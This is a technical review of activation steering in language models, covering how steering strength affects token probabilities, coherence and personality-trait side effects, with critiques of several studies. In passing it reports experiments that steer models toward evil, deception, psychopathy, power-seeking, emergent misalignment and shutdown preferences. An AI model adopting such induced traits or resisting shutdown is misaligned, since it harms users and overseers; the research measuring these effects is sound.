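Taimeskhanov and colleagues analyse a simplified language model in which they can calculate the effect of steering exactly. Each word in its vocabulary belongs to exactly one concept. Each text contains words from a single concept, and a word is more likely to come next if it belongs to the same concept as the text. The model stores one vector for each text and multiplies it by the output weights to get the logits, with no layers in between. They assume perfect training, so the model's probabilities equal the frequencies in its training data.

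The steering vector is the average stored vector of texts about the target concept minus the average for other texts. Adding it with coefficient $\alpha$ changes the probability of a word $z$ from $p(z)$ to

$$p_\alpha(z) = \frac{p(z)\,e^{\alpha M(z)}}{\sum_{z'} p(z')\,e^{\alpha M(z')}}$$

Here $M(z)$ is the word's margin, its average log-probability after target texts minus its average log-probability after the others. Words of the target concept have positive margins, and all other words have margins of zero or less. As the coefficient grows, each word's probability changes at the rate

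$$\frac{dp_\alpha(z)}{d\alpha} = p_\alpha(z)\left[M(z) - \overline{M}_\alpha\right]$$

where $\overline{M}_\alpha$ is the average margin, weighted by the current probabilities. A word gains probability as long as its margin is above this average. But steering keeps moving probability to words with high margins, which raises the average until it overtakes nearly every word. Only words with the very highest margin never fall. Words outside the target concept have lower margins, so they peak at lower coefficients than the target words.

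Take a target concept with two words, "deadly" with a margin of 3 and "cruel" with a margin of 2. All other words have a margin of 0. (The percentages are rounded.)

| Coefficient | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "deadly" | 0% | 1% | 13% | 52% | 79% | 92% |
| "cruel" | 1% | 5% | 24% | 35% | 20% | 8% |
| Both words | 1% | 6% | 38% | 88% | 99% | 100% |

The probability of "cruel" peaks at 37%, at a coefficient of about 1.75, then falls as "deadly" becomes more likely. The combined probability of the two words follows an S-curve. Their combined log-odds always rise, because target words have a higher average margin than the rest, and the probability flattens as it nears 100%. The log-odds need not rise in a straight line, and here their slope grows from about 2.2 at a coefficient of zero to almost 3 once "deadly" dominates.

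The probability of other concepts can fall steadily or rise for a while before falling. Taimeskhanov and colleagues write that a concept whose words have neither the highest nor the lowest margin returns to its unsteered probability at extreme strengths. But their own formula implies that the probability goes to zero, which fits the argument above, since the words with the highest margin end up with all the probability.

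In this simplified model, the target concept as a whole never declines. So if a trait score falls at high strength, the cause must be something the model leaves out or how the researchers scored the trait.

### The cost to prediction

Taimeskhanov and colleagues measure damage by cross-entropy, the average negative log-probability that the model gives to the word that actually comes next. Higher values mean worse predictions. For small coefficients, steering raises it by about

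$$\Delta \text{CE} \approx \frac{\alpha^2}{2}\sum_j \pi_j\,\text{Var}_j(M)$$

where $\pi_j$ is how often text $j$ occurs and $\text{Var}_j(M)$ is the variance of the margins of the words that can follow it. There is no term in $\alpha$ itself because the perfectly trained model starts at the lowest possible cross-entropy. At the bottom of a valley the ground is level, so a small step in either direction costs very little, and the cost then grows with the square of the distance.

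Doubling a small steering coefficient therefore doubles its effect on the log-odds between two words but roughly quadruples the damage. This quadratic relationship is an approximation that holds only near zero. In the "deadly" and "cruel" example, raising the coefficient from 0.25 to 0.5 already increases the damage almost fivefold.

The proof that steering always does harm also depends on perfect training. A real model isn't exactly at the minimum of its loss, so slight steering could improve its predictions.

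### Why very strong steering drowns out the prompt

At very high strength, damage stops growing because of layer normalisation, which the simplified model leaves out. Each layer of a real transformer rescales the residual stream to a standard length before reading it, so what the layer adds has a limited size however long the stream becomes. The push has no such limit. After the last layer, the stream is

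$$h + \alpha v + R(\alpha)$$

where $R(\alpha)$ stands for all the other changes that steering causes in later layers, and stays bounded. As $\alpha$ grows, $\alpha v$ makes up nearly all of the sum. The model normalises the stream once more before it computes the logits, and only the direction of the steering vector survives:

$$\text{logits} \rightarrow W\,\text{LN}(v)$$

Here $W$ contains the output weights and $\text{LN}$ is the normalisation. The prompt no longer appears in the formula, so the model gives the same next-token probabilities for every prompt. For strong negative steering, $-v$ replaces $v$.

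This limit could explain why the average probabilities that Bigelow and colleagues measured in Llama-3.1-8B drifted to 0.5 at high strength. Their items were balanced, so a model that ignored the question would average 0.5.

### Results on eleven models

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested these predictions on eleven models. The smallest was a one-layer network with 9 million parameters, and the rest were versions of GPT-2, Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Llama 2 and Mistral, up to Qwen 3 8B. They steered toward twelve concepts, including traits such as evil and sycophancy and topics such as mathematics. In the main experiments, they computed each steering vector by contrasting 500 passages in which Gemma 3 12B expressed the concept with 500 texts that the model to be steered wrote from an empty prompt.

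The prediction for single words held best. Of the eight most probable next tokens at a coefficient of 200, most rose and then fell in probability as steering strength increased, while a few kept rising. Choosing tokens this way favours ones that rise, but it doesn't explain why most then fell. When the steering was applied to early layers, the tokens often had little to do with the concept.

The S-curve prediction was less reliable for whole concepts, though still right more often than not. At each strength, Gemma 3 12B judged whether the concept was present in 32 sampled replies to each of 12 prompts. The curves were cleaner for joy than for lying, and least clean in early layers. At some strengths the most probable token was a punctuation mark, and the replies degenerated.

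One apparent reversal came from the scoring. In Gemma 3 1B, the curve for evil rose, dipped and rose again. The early rise occurred because the judge counted replies with words like "cold" and "sad" as evil, and a stricter judging prompt removed most of it. The original prompt also included an instruction to accept any related word, even in a nonsensical sentence, so many of the replies on the upper plateau of these curves may be incoherent.

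Cross-entropy on a million tokens of web text rose in all the models as steering strength moved away from zero in either direction, and it levelled off at high strength, as the theory predicts.

### Leaving the region of normal activations

Xu and colleagues separate the choice between two answers from the model's ability to give either one. If $P_{+}$ and $P_{-}$ are the probabilities of the target answer and its opposite, they compute

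$$\text{preference} = \log\frac{P_{+}}{P_{-}} \qquad\qquad \text{utility} = \log\frac{P_{+}+P_{-}}{1-P_{+}-P_{-}}$$

A model that assigns probabilities of 60% and 30% to the two answers has a preference of 0.69 and a utility of 2.2. If steering reduces those probabilities to 0.6% and 0.3%, the preference stays at 0.69 but the utility falls to −4.7. Utility is a rougher guide for written answers, because a model can write a good reply that matches neither of the two prepared texts.

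As the steering coefficient moved away from zero in Gemma-2-9B (layer 20) and Qwen-2.5-7B (layer 14), preference changed almost linearly, then curved, then levelled off. Utility was highest near zero, fell on both sides and then stabilised. In some cases it rose slightly under weak steering before it fell.

Their explanation is geometric. Activations from ordinary text occupy only a small part of the space, and the later layers have learned to work with that part. Steering moves an activation along a straight line, which sooner or later leaves the familiar region, and the later layers then decode it less reliably. Xu and colleagues describe the loss by a factor between 0 and 1,

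$$D(\alpha) = \left(1+\frac{(\alpha-\alpha_0)^2}{L}\right)^{-p}$$

where $\alpha_0$ is the coefficient at which the line meets the familiar region, $L$ sets how far the activation can move before decoding suffers, and $p$ sets how fast it then gets worse. These constants can differ between positive and negative steering. The fitted curves are

$$\text{preference} = (c + b\alpha)\,D(\alpha) + d \qquad\qquad \text{utility} = c_u\,D_u(\alpha) + d_u$$

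When steering strength is near zero, $D$ is close to 1 and preference follows a straight line with slope $b$. Utility has no such slope because Xu and colleagues assume that the steering vector doesn't directly make valid answers more or less likely.

The effect of high strength depends on $p$. The next table shows preference when $b = 1$, $L = 4$ and all other constants are zero.

| Coefficient | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | Shape |
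|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $p = 0.25$ | 0.95 | 1.68 | 2.67 | 3.94 | Keeps rising |
| $p = 0.5$ | 0.89 | 1.41 | 1.79 | 1.94 | Levels off at 2 |
| $p = 1$ | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.47 | Rises and falls |

So one formula can fit continued growth, saturation or reversal. It has up to nine constants for each preference curve, so a high $R^2$ is fairly easy to reach. A better test is whether a curve fitted to one set of items predicts the answers to another. These are the $R^2$ values for mean-difference vectors on the psychopathy items.

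| | Gemma, preference | Gemma, utility | Qwen, preference | Qwen, utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main fit | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| New fit to the test items | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Training fit applied to the test items | −0.14 | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.37 |

A negative $R^2$ means the curve predicts worse than a flat line at the average. A new fit to Gemma's test items reaches an $R^2$ of 0.89, so the formula can describe them, but with different constants. The test items may start at different log-odds. Predictions were better for power-seeking, with an $R^2$ for preference of 0.99 in Gemma and 0.94 in Qwen.

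Even a perfect fit wouldn't establish the geometric explanation, because layer normalisation alone can give the same formula. Suppose that the unsteered stream has length $H$, that the steering vector has length 1 and stands at right angles to the stream, and that later layers pass the push on unchanged. By Pythagoras, the steered stream has length $\sqrt{H^2+\alpha^2}$, and normalisation divides by that length. The log-odds, which would otherwise be $a + b\alpha$, become

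$$\frac{a+b\alpha}{\sqrt{1+\alpha^2/H^2}}$$

This is the preference formula of Xu and colleagues with $p = 0.5$, $L = H^2$, $c = a$ and the remaining constants at zero. The log-odds level off here without the activation leaving any special region. To distinguish between the explanations, researchers could check whether the distance between steered and ordinary activations predicts the loss better than the length of the added steering vector does.

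### The inverted U in written answers

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama 3.1 8B toward 50 behaviours at layer 15, with coefficients from 1 to 20. The behaviours included personality traits, misaligned behaviours such as deception, character types such as pirates, formatting styles, and public figures such as Marie Curie. GPT-4.1 rated each reply from 0 to 100 on the target behaviour, coherence and relevance to the question, with a separate call for each.

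Trait expression rose and then fell as the steering coefficient increased, while coherence and relevance fell from the start and approached zero at the highest coefficients. The similar curves in *What Can We Actually Steer?* seem to come from the same experiments, so they are not independent confirmation.

Averaged over all trials, coherence was 49.3 with steering and about 88 with prompting. Relevance was 44.0 with steering, compared with 78.6 for prompted Llama and 82.4 for prompted GPT-4.1. Such averages depend heavily on how many high coefficients they include, so they are weak evidence of coherence at the best setting.

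The decline in the trait score may be compatible with Taimeskhanov and colleagues' S-curve, because the two groups scored different things. Taimeskhanov and colleagues' judge checked for any word related to the concept, so a reply that repeats "murderous" forty times passes. A judge with a detailed rubric for the whole reply may give the same text a low score. The same outputs could therefore produce an S-curve in one study and an inverted U in the other.

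An inverted U also doesn't show that the remaining valid answers express less of the trait. In this invented example, the researcher scores every invalid answer as 0.

| Coefficient | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of valid answers | 100% | 90% | 50% | 10% |
| Average trait score of valid answers | 30 | 70 | 90 | 95 |
| Average trait score of all answers | 30 | 63 | 45 | 10 |

The valid answers show more of the trait at every step, but the average over all answers hides this because it peaks at strength 1. Averaging only the valid answers can hide how few there are. DeepSeek's neuroticism score of 0.93, for example, came from only 14% of its answers. Reporting both averages with the share of valid answers avoids both problems.

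Scores can therefore be low under weak steering because the model's behaviour has barely changed, and low under strong steering because its replies are no longer coherent. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), all 313 replies from Qwen3.5-27B were coherent at a coefficient of 1, but only one met the criterion for misalignment. Only 63 replies were still coherent at a coefficient of 3, and only four at 5.

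A milder loss of quality can look like saturation. In *Single-Coordinate Activation Steering for Controllable Social Stance in Language Models* (2026), three language models rated how distant a steered model's replies were, without knowing the steering strength. Their ratings generally rose up to coefficients of ±0.4 but stopped rising at ±0.5, where the replies became vaguer instead of colder.

Bas and Novak also found that vectors built from more examples tolerated higher coefficients. For a vegan persona, a larger dataset moved the peak to a higher coefficient and delayed the collapse. They attribute this to less noise in the vector, but they also report that the raw difference between positive and negative activations shrank as the dataset grew. If they multiplied that shorter vector by the coefficient, the same coefficient produced a weaker push, which would shift the whole curve to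 the right even if the vector were no better.

### Fluent text and general ability

Steering can be strong enough to be useful without reducing coherence much. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, gave Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.6-27B system prompts that told them to be dishonest or dismissive, then steered them back toward honesty or compassion. A coefficient of 1 moves an activation by the full distance between the average activations for good and bad replies, or about two centroid units. They tried coefficients from 1 to 5 at every layer. gpt-oss-120b rated the trait and coherence independently, and they chose the setting with the highest trait score that kept at least 90% of normal coherence.

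| Llama-3.3-70B | Honesty | Coherence | Compassion | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good prompt, no steering | 93 | 95 | 81 | 94 |
| Malicious prompt, no steering | 24 | 94 | 25 | 88 |
| Malicious prompt, with steering | 75 | 89 | 78 | 87 |

The steered rows use a coefficient of 4 at layer 26 for honesty and 2 at layer 29 for compassion. High coherence at these settings is partly due to selection under the 90% rule. Coherence collapsed at other layers, and with strong compassion steering it dropped severely beyond layer 30.

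Steering reduced general ability even where the text stayed fluent. At the same selected settings, it lowered Llama's scores on MMLU and on two tests of open-ended answers, MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, and at higher coefficients the scores collapsed. A judge that rates grammar and structure can miss this loss, because a fluent answer can still be wrong.

Replies also grew longer under compassion steering, from about 360 tokens to about 1,000 at coefficients of 4 and above. The limit was 1,024 tokens, so most of these replies were probably cut off. Ten-turn conversations with compassion steering had problems that did not appear in single replies. Coherence declined over the turns, and the model repeated itself more than it did without steering.

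Herbster and colleagues instead steered only tokens whose activations lie on the wrong side of a boundary between good and bad replies. One version moves each such activation toward its mirror image across the boundary, with a push proportional to its distance from the boundary. This version preserved general ability best but restored less honesty in Llama, scoring 62 against 75 for the fixed push. Some of the damage from ordinary steering therefore comes from pushing activations that needed no correction.

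### How forced choice hides a collapse

A judge can see from written answers that something has gone wrong, but a questionnaire limited to the letters A to E always returns a score, even when the model would otherwise have written something else. The following numbers are invented.

| Coefficient | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total probability of A to E | 98% | 95% | 30% | 0.1% |
| Score from A to E alone | 3.2 | 4.3 | 4.6 | 3.9 |

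In the second row, the five answer letters together hold only a thousandth of the probability at strength 6, and their ranking may have nothing to do with the statement. The scores therefore may not show a trait that saturates and then reverses, although they look that way.

When steering is so strong that the prompt almost stops mattering, the model gives the same letter to every item. The effect on the score depends on how the items are worded. On a balanced questionnaire, where half the items are reverse-keyed, the score returns to the midpoint of 3, as if steering had made the model neutral. If all the items are forward-keyed, the score can go to either extreme, as if steering had worked perfectly or had backfired.

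The total probability of the permitted answers is easy to record, since the program has already computed the logits. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) uses it to check that a model's preference has really shifted from continuing to shutting down. For each letter, the researchers add the probabilities of the token with and without a leading space. If $m_A$ and $m_B$ are the results, the two quantities to report are

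$$\text{valid mass} = m_A + m_B \qquad\qquad \text{share of A} = \frac{m_A}{m_A+m_B}$$

A low valid mass does not always mean collapse, because the model may be about to refuse or to begin a sentence such as "I would choose B." A high valid mass can also come with a meaningless answer. If a steering vector contains a push toward the letter "A", strong steering can put almost all the probability on "A" whatever the question. Presenting each item in both orders, as the Qwen experiment does, exposes this failure, because a model that responds to the content of the options should change its letter when they are swapped.

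When the model writes its answer freely, researchers can count valid responses directly. In Buchan's experiment on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, more than 88% of responses were valid in every category of statement at coefficients up to 2, but fewer than 68% at a coefficient of 4.

### Free text at the same strength

Free text shows whether the model can still write at a given steering strength. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026) describes two tests that each strength should pass. In the first, a program flags replies that have fewer than four words, repeat more than half of their three-word sequences, or use too few different words. At least 75% of replies must pass. In the second, the researchers feed the steered text back into the model without the steering vector and check whether the activations have moved in the intended direction. They remove the vector because it would shift the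 activations even if the text had not changed.

The first test detects steering that is too strong, and the second detects steering that is too weak. Neither checks whether a reply answers the question. The two tests could also give different results for unusual failures. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5 models steered strongly enough toward an emotion began to write Chinese words related to it, such as the word for "invade" when steered toward hostility. A program that counts English words would classify such text as incoherent, even though it still expresses the emotion.

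Each answer format needs its own check. Llama's Chinese and Korean results in Han and colleagues' experiment suggest that fluent free text doesn't guarantee valid questionnaire answers at the same strength. Conversely, a model may name a plausible letter or amount and then write nonsense. Such errors may partly explain why offers rose again under strong negative steering in Sun and Zhang's games.

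Researchers also have to find the coherent range again for each model and trait. Frising and Balcells's limit of 0.4 applies to one way of steering Llama 3.3 70B. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) used a coefficient for sycophancy of 0.2 in the base version of Apertus-8B and 0.5 in the instruction-tuned version, each chosen to preserve coherence.

A fairer comparison between models or methods fixes coherence and lets the coefficient vary. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) does this for persona traits. At a coherence of 80, constant mean-difference steering reached trait scores of 46.1 in Llama-3.2-3B, 49.8 in Llama-3.1-8B and 74.8 in Qwen2.5-7B. At the coherence each model had under prompting, the scores were 28.9, 30.2 and 34.8. Qwen's lead over the larger Llama model shrinks from 25 points to less than 5, so even a comparison at fixed coherence depends on the level researchers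 choose.

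## Shifts in personality traits that were not targeted

Steering a model toward one personality trait usually changes its scores on others, even at strengths where it still writes fluently. In one experiment on Llama-3-8B, the largest off-target shift was on average as big as the change in the target trait. Some off-target shifts come from the geometry of the activations, and some come from the questionnaires and judges. Others may be expected, since personality traits are correlated in people too.

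### The overlap account

The linear approximation for a single item also applies to items that measure another trait. Let $v_A$ be the steering vector for trait A, and let $g_B$ be the direction at the steered layer that most quickly raises the log-odds of answers high in trait B. For small pushes, a coefficient of $\alpha$ changes those log-odds by

$$\Delta_B = \alpha\, g_B^{\top} v_A = \alpha\,\|g_B\|\,\|v_A\|\cos(g_B, v_A)$$

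The off-target shift is therefore proportional to the steering strength and to the overlap between the two directions. Suppose both directions have length 1, the cosine between them is 0.3, $v_A$ raises the log-odds for its own trait by 1 per unit of steering strength, and all items start at 50%.

| Coefficient | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds, trait A | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Log-odds, trait B | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
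| Probability, trait A | 50% | 73% | 88% | 98% |
| Probability, trait B | 50% | 57% | 65% | 77% |

When steering targets trait A, the log-odds of the untargeted trait B always shift by 30% as much as those of A. In probabilities, B catches up as A saturates. Raising the steering coefficient from 2 to 4 increases A by 10 percentage points and B by 12, so steering harder on a nearly saturated trait mostly adds side effects.

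Researchers usually report a different overlap, the cosine between the two steering vectors $v_A$ and $v_B$. This is a good substitute only if $v_B$ points the same way as $g_B$, which it often doesn't. For example, suppose $v_A = (1, 0)$, $v_B = (0, 1)$, $g_A = (0.95, -0.3)$ and $g_B = (0.3, 0.95)$. Steering toward A then raises B by 0.3 per unit and steering toward B *lowers* A by 0.3 per unit, even though the cosine between the steering vectors is zero.

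### Shifts that come from the test

Off-target shifts can also arise from how researchers measure the traits. For instance, a question about talking to a lonely guest at a party measures both extraversion and agreeableness, so a change in either trait affects both scores. Social desirability, the tendency to give answers that look good, links traits more broadly, because people generally admire all of the Big Five except neuroticism. *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues, 2025) suggests that instruction tuning strongly optimises models for low neuroticism and high agreeableness. A steering vector that partly undoes this training would shift several traits at once.

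Shifts in untargeted traits may also come from a general push toward agreement or from general damage to the model. The directions of the shifts help to tell these sources apart, as in this example of steering extraversion.

| Source | Steering toward extraversion | Steering away from it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared items | Traits with shared items change | The same traits change in reverse |
| Social desirability | Neuroticism falls, the other traits rise | Neuroticism rises, the other traits fall |
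| Agreement | All traits rise, including neuroticism, if most items are forward-keyed | All traits fall |
| Damage | Scores drift, for example toward the midpoint | Scores drift the same way |

### Curves for the other traits

Blas and colleagues scored all five traits while steering one, which gave them 520 curves for traits they had not targeted. A straight line explained at least 75% of the variance in 55.58% of these curves, compared with 96.15% of the curves for target traits. Some of the remaining curves may be flat rather than strongly bent, because a straight line explains little of the variance when a trait doesn't move and its scores only fluctuate randomly.

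To summarise the side effects in each model, Blas and colleagues define leakage as

$$\lambda = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i}\frac{1}{4}\sum_{j\neq i}|M_{ij}| \qquad\qquad M_{ij} = \frac{r_{ij}^{\uparrow}+r_{ij}^{\downarrow}}{2}$$

where $r_{ij}^{\uparrow}$ is the correlation between the scores on the steered trait $i$ and another trait $j$ as they steer toward $i$, and $r_{ij}^{\downarrow}$ is the same correlation as they steer away from it. Leakage was 0.7 in gemma-3-12b-it and Qwen3-1.7B, 0.6 in gemma-3-27b-it and Qwen3-32B, and 0.4 in Qwen3-8B.

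Blas and colleagues describe leakage as how far the other traits move per unit of steering, but they calculate it as a correlation, which measures how consistently two traits move together, regardless of how far each moves. If the target rises linearly from 3 to 5 while another trait rises linearly from 3.0 to 3.1, their correlation is 1, just as it would be if the other trait also rose to 5. Leakage therefore can't support their conclusion that the vectors affect the target trait most strongly. Dividing the change in the other trait by the change in the target would give 0.05 in the first case and 1 in the second.

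The formula can also miss damage. If a trait rises whether the researchers steer toward the target or away from it, the two correlations have opposite signs and cancel. Another problem is that the calculation uses only curves with an $R^2$ of at least 0.75. When two scores both follow the coefficient that closely, the correlation between them must be at least 0.5 in absolute value. A leakage of 0.4, as in Qwen3-8B, is therefore possible only if opposite signs cancelled or missing pairs were counted as zero.

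### Comparison with two broad factors in people

Psychologists have proposed that the Big Five traits form two broader factors in people. Stability combines conscientiousness, agreeableness and low neuroticism, and plasticity combines extraversion and openness. Blas and colleagues checked whether steering produces the four relations between traits that this theory predicts. A language model passes for a pair of traits only if the correlation has the predicted sign when steering toward and away from each trait, four correlations in all.

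| Pair | Predicted relation | Models that passed, out of 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness and conscientiousness | Positive | 10 |
| Neuroticism and agreeableness | Negative | 9 |
| Extraversion and openness | Positive | 4 |
| Neuroticism and conscientiousness | Negative | 1 |

That makes 24 passes in 52 cases, or 46.15%, and no model passed for all four pairs. The 52 cases include at least two with no defined correlation. Blas and colleagues conclude that the models depart from the human pattern. But the agreement is better than the percentage suggests, because a case passes only if all four signs are right. Random signs would pass about 6% of the time (1 in 16), although the four signs are probably not independent.

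A pass is also weak evidence for two factors rather than one. If steering moved a model along a single dimension from bad to good, neuroticism would fall as the other four traits rose, and the model would pass for every pair. To distinguish two factors from one, researchers would also need to show that traits from different factors affect each other less than traits within the same factor do.

### Vectors at right angles

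Feng and colleagues describe their Big Five vectors for Qwen2.5-7B as approximately orthogonal, meaning that vectors for different traits are nearly at right angles. They found exceptions, such as the similarity between the "nervous" and "careless" vectors, which they attribute to texts that describe anxious people as inattentive or clumsy. They argue that such overlaps do little harm because the side effects remain predictable.

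Adding the vectors for "outgoing" and "compassionate" raised both extraversion and agreeableness, while subtracting the "compassionate" vector from the "outgoing" vector kept extraversion high but lowered agreeableness. Combined vectors can therefore steer two traits in chosen directions at once. Showing that the vectors act independently would also require scores for the traits that were not targeted.

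If overlap between steering vectors caused the side effects, removing it should reduce them without changing the vectors much. For two vectors with a cosine of 0.3, removing the overlap leaves one unchanged and shortens the other by only 5%. Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026), in *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, tested this in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Ministral-8B-Instruct. They built five vectors from texts labelled high or low in each trait, then adjusted all five together so that every pair was at right angles. The steered models answered interview-style questions from a Big Five inventory, and GPT-4o-mini rated the answers from 1 to 5 on each trait.

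The table gives the difference in ratings between positive and negative steering, averaged over the five steered traits.

| | Llama, original | Llama, right angles | Ministral, original | Ministral, right angles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target trait | 3.1 | 3.1 | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| Largest off-target shift | 3.1 | 2.9 | 2.6 | 2.2 |

The adjustment removed all overlap between the vectors but reduced the largest off-target shift by only about 7% in Llama and 15% in Ministral. Ministral's neuroticism vector barely affected neuroticism, with a difference of 0.7 before the adjustment and almost none after it, but it moved another trait by more than 1 point both before and after.

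Reporting only the largest of four shifts makes the typical side effect look bigger than it is, so the full results for Llama are more informative. These are the differences after the adjustment, with the three traits of the stability factor first.

| Steered trait | Agreeableness | Conscientiousness | Neuroticism | Extraversion | Openness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 3.67 | 2.78 | −3.11 | 2.44 | 2.89 |
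| Conscientiousness | 2.56 | 2.89 | −2.00 | −1.11 | 1.44 |
| Neuroticism | −3.13 | −2.50 | 3.25 | −1.63 | −1.38 |
| Extraversion | 1.25 | −0.38 | −2.50 | 3.00 | 1.88 |
| Openness | 2.70 | 1.90 | −3.00 | 3.00 | 2.90 |

Traits that were not targeted shift by 2.2 points on average, about 70% of the average change in the targeted trait. Of the 20 off-target shifts, 18 have the sign we would expect if steering moved the model along a single line from bad to good. The two exceptions both involve conscientiousness and extraversion. Bhandari and colleagues similarly suggest that steering moves the model along a broad social axis. A general tendency to agree with questionnaire items can't explain the pattern, because it would usually raise neuroticism along with the other traits. Damage to the model that is the same in both steering directions would cancel when the scores for one direction are subtracted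 from those for the other.

The shifts also show signs of the two factors found in human personality. Shifts between traits in the same factor average 2.6 points, compared with 1.9 for other pairs.

However, some of the overlap may come from the judge. The differences in each row are nearly always multiples of 1/8, 1/9 or 1/10, matching the number of inventory items for the steered trait. GPT-4o-mini therefore seems to have rated all five traits from the same eight to ten answers to questions about the steered trait. An answer that sounds warm and cheerful could easily get high ratings for every trait except neuroticism. Asking separate questions about each trait, and having the judge rate only that trait from the answers, would reduce this problem.

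Making the vectors perpendicular also reduced their signal to 83–94% of the original in Llama, and the text became less fluent. For openness, the fluency rating fell from 5.0 to about 4.4 under positive steering and from 3.8 to about 2.8 under negative steering. The comparison ratings come from an earlier paper by the same group, so differences between the two experiments may account for part of the drop.

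Bhandari and colleagues also tried a sequential method, which removes from each vector its overlap with the ones before it. The resulting conscientiousness vector lowered conscientiousness by 3.00 points, and the extraversion vector lowered extraversion by 3.13. They attribute this to the order of the steps, but removing overlap can only shorten a vector and turn it by up to a right angle, which is not enough to reverse it. The software is a more likely cause, because common routines for this calculation may return a vector with its sign flipped. If so, the conscientiousness vector was the most selective in the study. It changed openness, agreeableness and neuroticism by at most 0.22 points each, though it changed extraversion by 2.33.

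### Training vectors in sequence

Hoppe, Khachaturov and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time*, steer several traits at once by training a probe for each trait in turn and using its weights as a steering vector. They train the second probe on a mixture of ordinary activations and activations already steered with the first vector, and continue in the same way for later traits. Each new probe therefore learns to recognise its trait despite the changes that the earlier vectors cause.

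Hoppe and colleagues tried to steer Llama-3-8B-Instruct toward high extraversion, low agreeableness and high neuroticism without changing the other two traits. They report that the steered model came close to this profile and describe control of the traits as nearly independent. But they tuned the coefficient for each trait to reach the target, so a side effect of one vector could have offset that of another. The result shows that steering can come close to a chosen profile, but it doesn't show that changing one coefficient leaves the other traits unchanged.

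The plot of trait profiles also omits the most relevant comparison, vectors trained separately and applied together. Hoppe and colleagues explain that this combination made the text incoherent before the traits changed much. In Bhandari and colleagues' experiment, separately built vectors changed traits a lot, but only one vector was active at a time. The incoherence may therefore come from combining steering at several layers, which is a different problem from one vector changing several traits.

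### Joint directions and sums of single ones

If the effects of steering vectors add, a researcher can combine two traits by adding their vectors. In *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions*, Zai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked whether such a sum matches a vector built for the combination. They used eight tendencies from psychologist Carl Jung's typology: thinking, feeling, sensing and intuition, each in an introverted and an extraverted form. The typology has little scientific support, and they treat it only as a convenient set of scores.

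They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B-IT play more than 2,100 fictional characters and fill in a questionnaire. The vector for one tendency is the average activation for the ten highest-scoring characters minus that for the ten lowest. For a joint vector, they ranked the characters by the sum of two scores instead. They then looked for the weights that best reproduce the joint vector $u_{12}$ from the single ones:

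$$u_{12} = w_1u_1 + w_2u_2 + r$$

The length of the remainder $r$ measures how much of the joint vector the single vectors don't account for. It is 0 for a perfect match and about 1 for a random vector, since all the joint vectors have length 1. The table gives averages over twelve pairs of tendencies.

| Length of the remainder | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using the two matching tendencies | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.19 |
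| Using two unrelated tendencies | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.38 |

By Pythagoras, a remainder of 0.38 contains about 14% of the squared length, so the matching vectors account for roughly 86% of the joint vector's squared length in Llama. Even unrelated vectors account for about 41%, so vectors for different tendencies have a lot in common. The values in Gemma are low partly because its vectors are even more similar to each other. For half of the pairs in Gemma, one of the two weights was 0.15 or less, so the joint vector was mostly a copy of one vector.

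Zai and colleagues conclude that single vectors capture only part of a joint target. However, each vector depends on only 20 characters, and a different 20 would give a somewhat different vector for the same tendency, so some of what the vectors fail to capture is noise. Splitting the characters into two groups and comparing the vectors from each would show how much is noise.

The remainder also matters only if it changes the model's answers. A joint vector for introverted thinking and extraverted intuition moved both scores in Llama, but Zai and colleagues did not steer with the weighted sum for comparison. Zeng and colleagues steered pairs of traits together and found that the outcome depends on whether the model shows each trait by default or only when steered. The effects of a simple sum of vectors are therefore unlikely to be equally predictable for all pairs.

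### Forecasting side effects

If the overlap account is right, researchers who know the directions that drive the other traits could predict side effects without steering the model. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea on 67 behaviours, such as thoroughness, empathy and refusal, in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. Most of these behaviours are not personality traits, but the study measures side effects far more systematically than the Big Five experiments do.

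They first measured the actual side effects by steering with about 50 vectors per model, at five strengths within the coherent range. Another model rated every response on all 67 behaviours, and they fitted a slope for each behaviour. Between 33% and 50% of the off-target shifts were statistically significant. The median significant shift was 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale over the full range of strengths, compared with about 0.007 for random directions.

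As in the Big Five results, a single pattern accounts for much of the change in untargeted traits. It runs from brief to elaborate responses and explains about 64% of the variance in these shifts. Response length itself accounts for at most 19% of the shifts.

The effects were often asymmetric. When two behaviours significantly affected each other, the effects had opposite signs in 18% to 26% of cases. In Gemma-3-4B, steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. The cosine between two steering vectors can't predict both effects, because it is the same in either order. The best version of the cosine measure explained only 23% of the variance.

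To forecast the side effects, Ong and colleagues estimate the two missing parts of the overlap account from ordinary, unsteered text. A matrix $W$ predicts later activations from earlier ones, and a probe $r_j$ predicts the rating for behaviour $j$ from those later activations. The forecast for steering with vector $v_i$ is

$$\hat{M}_{ij} = (Wv_i)^{\top} r_j$$

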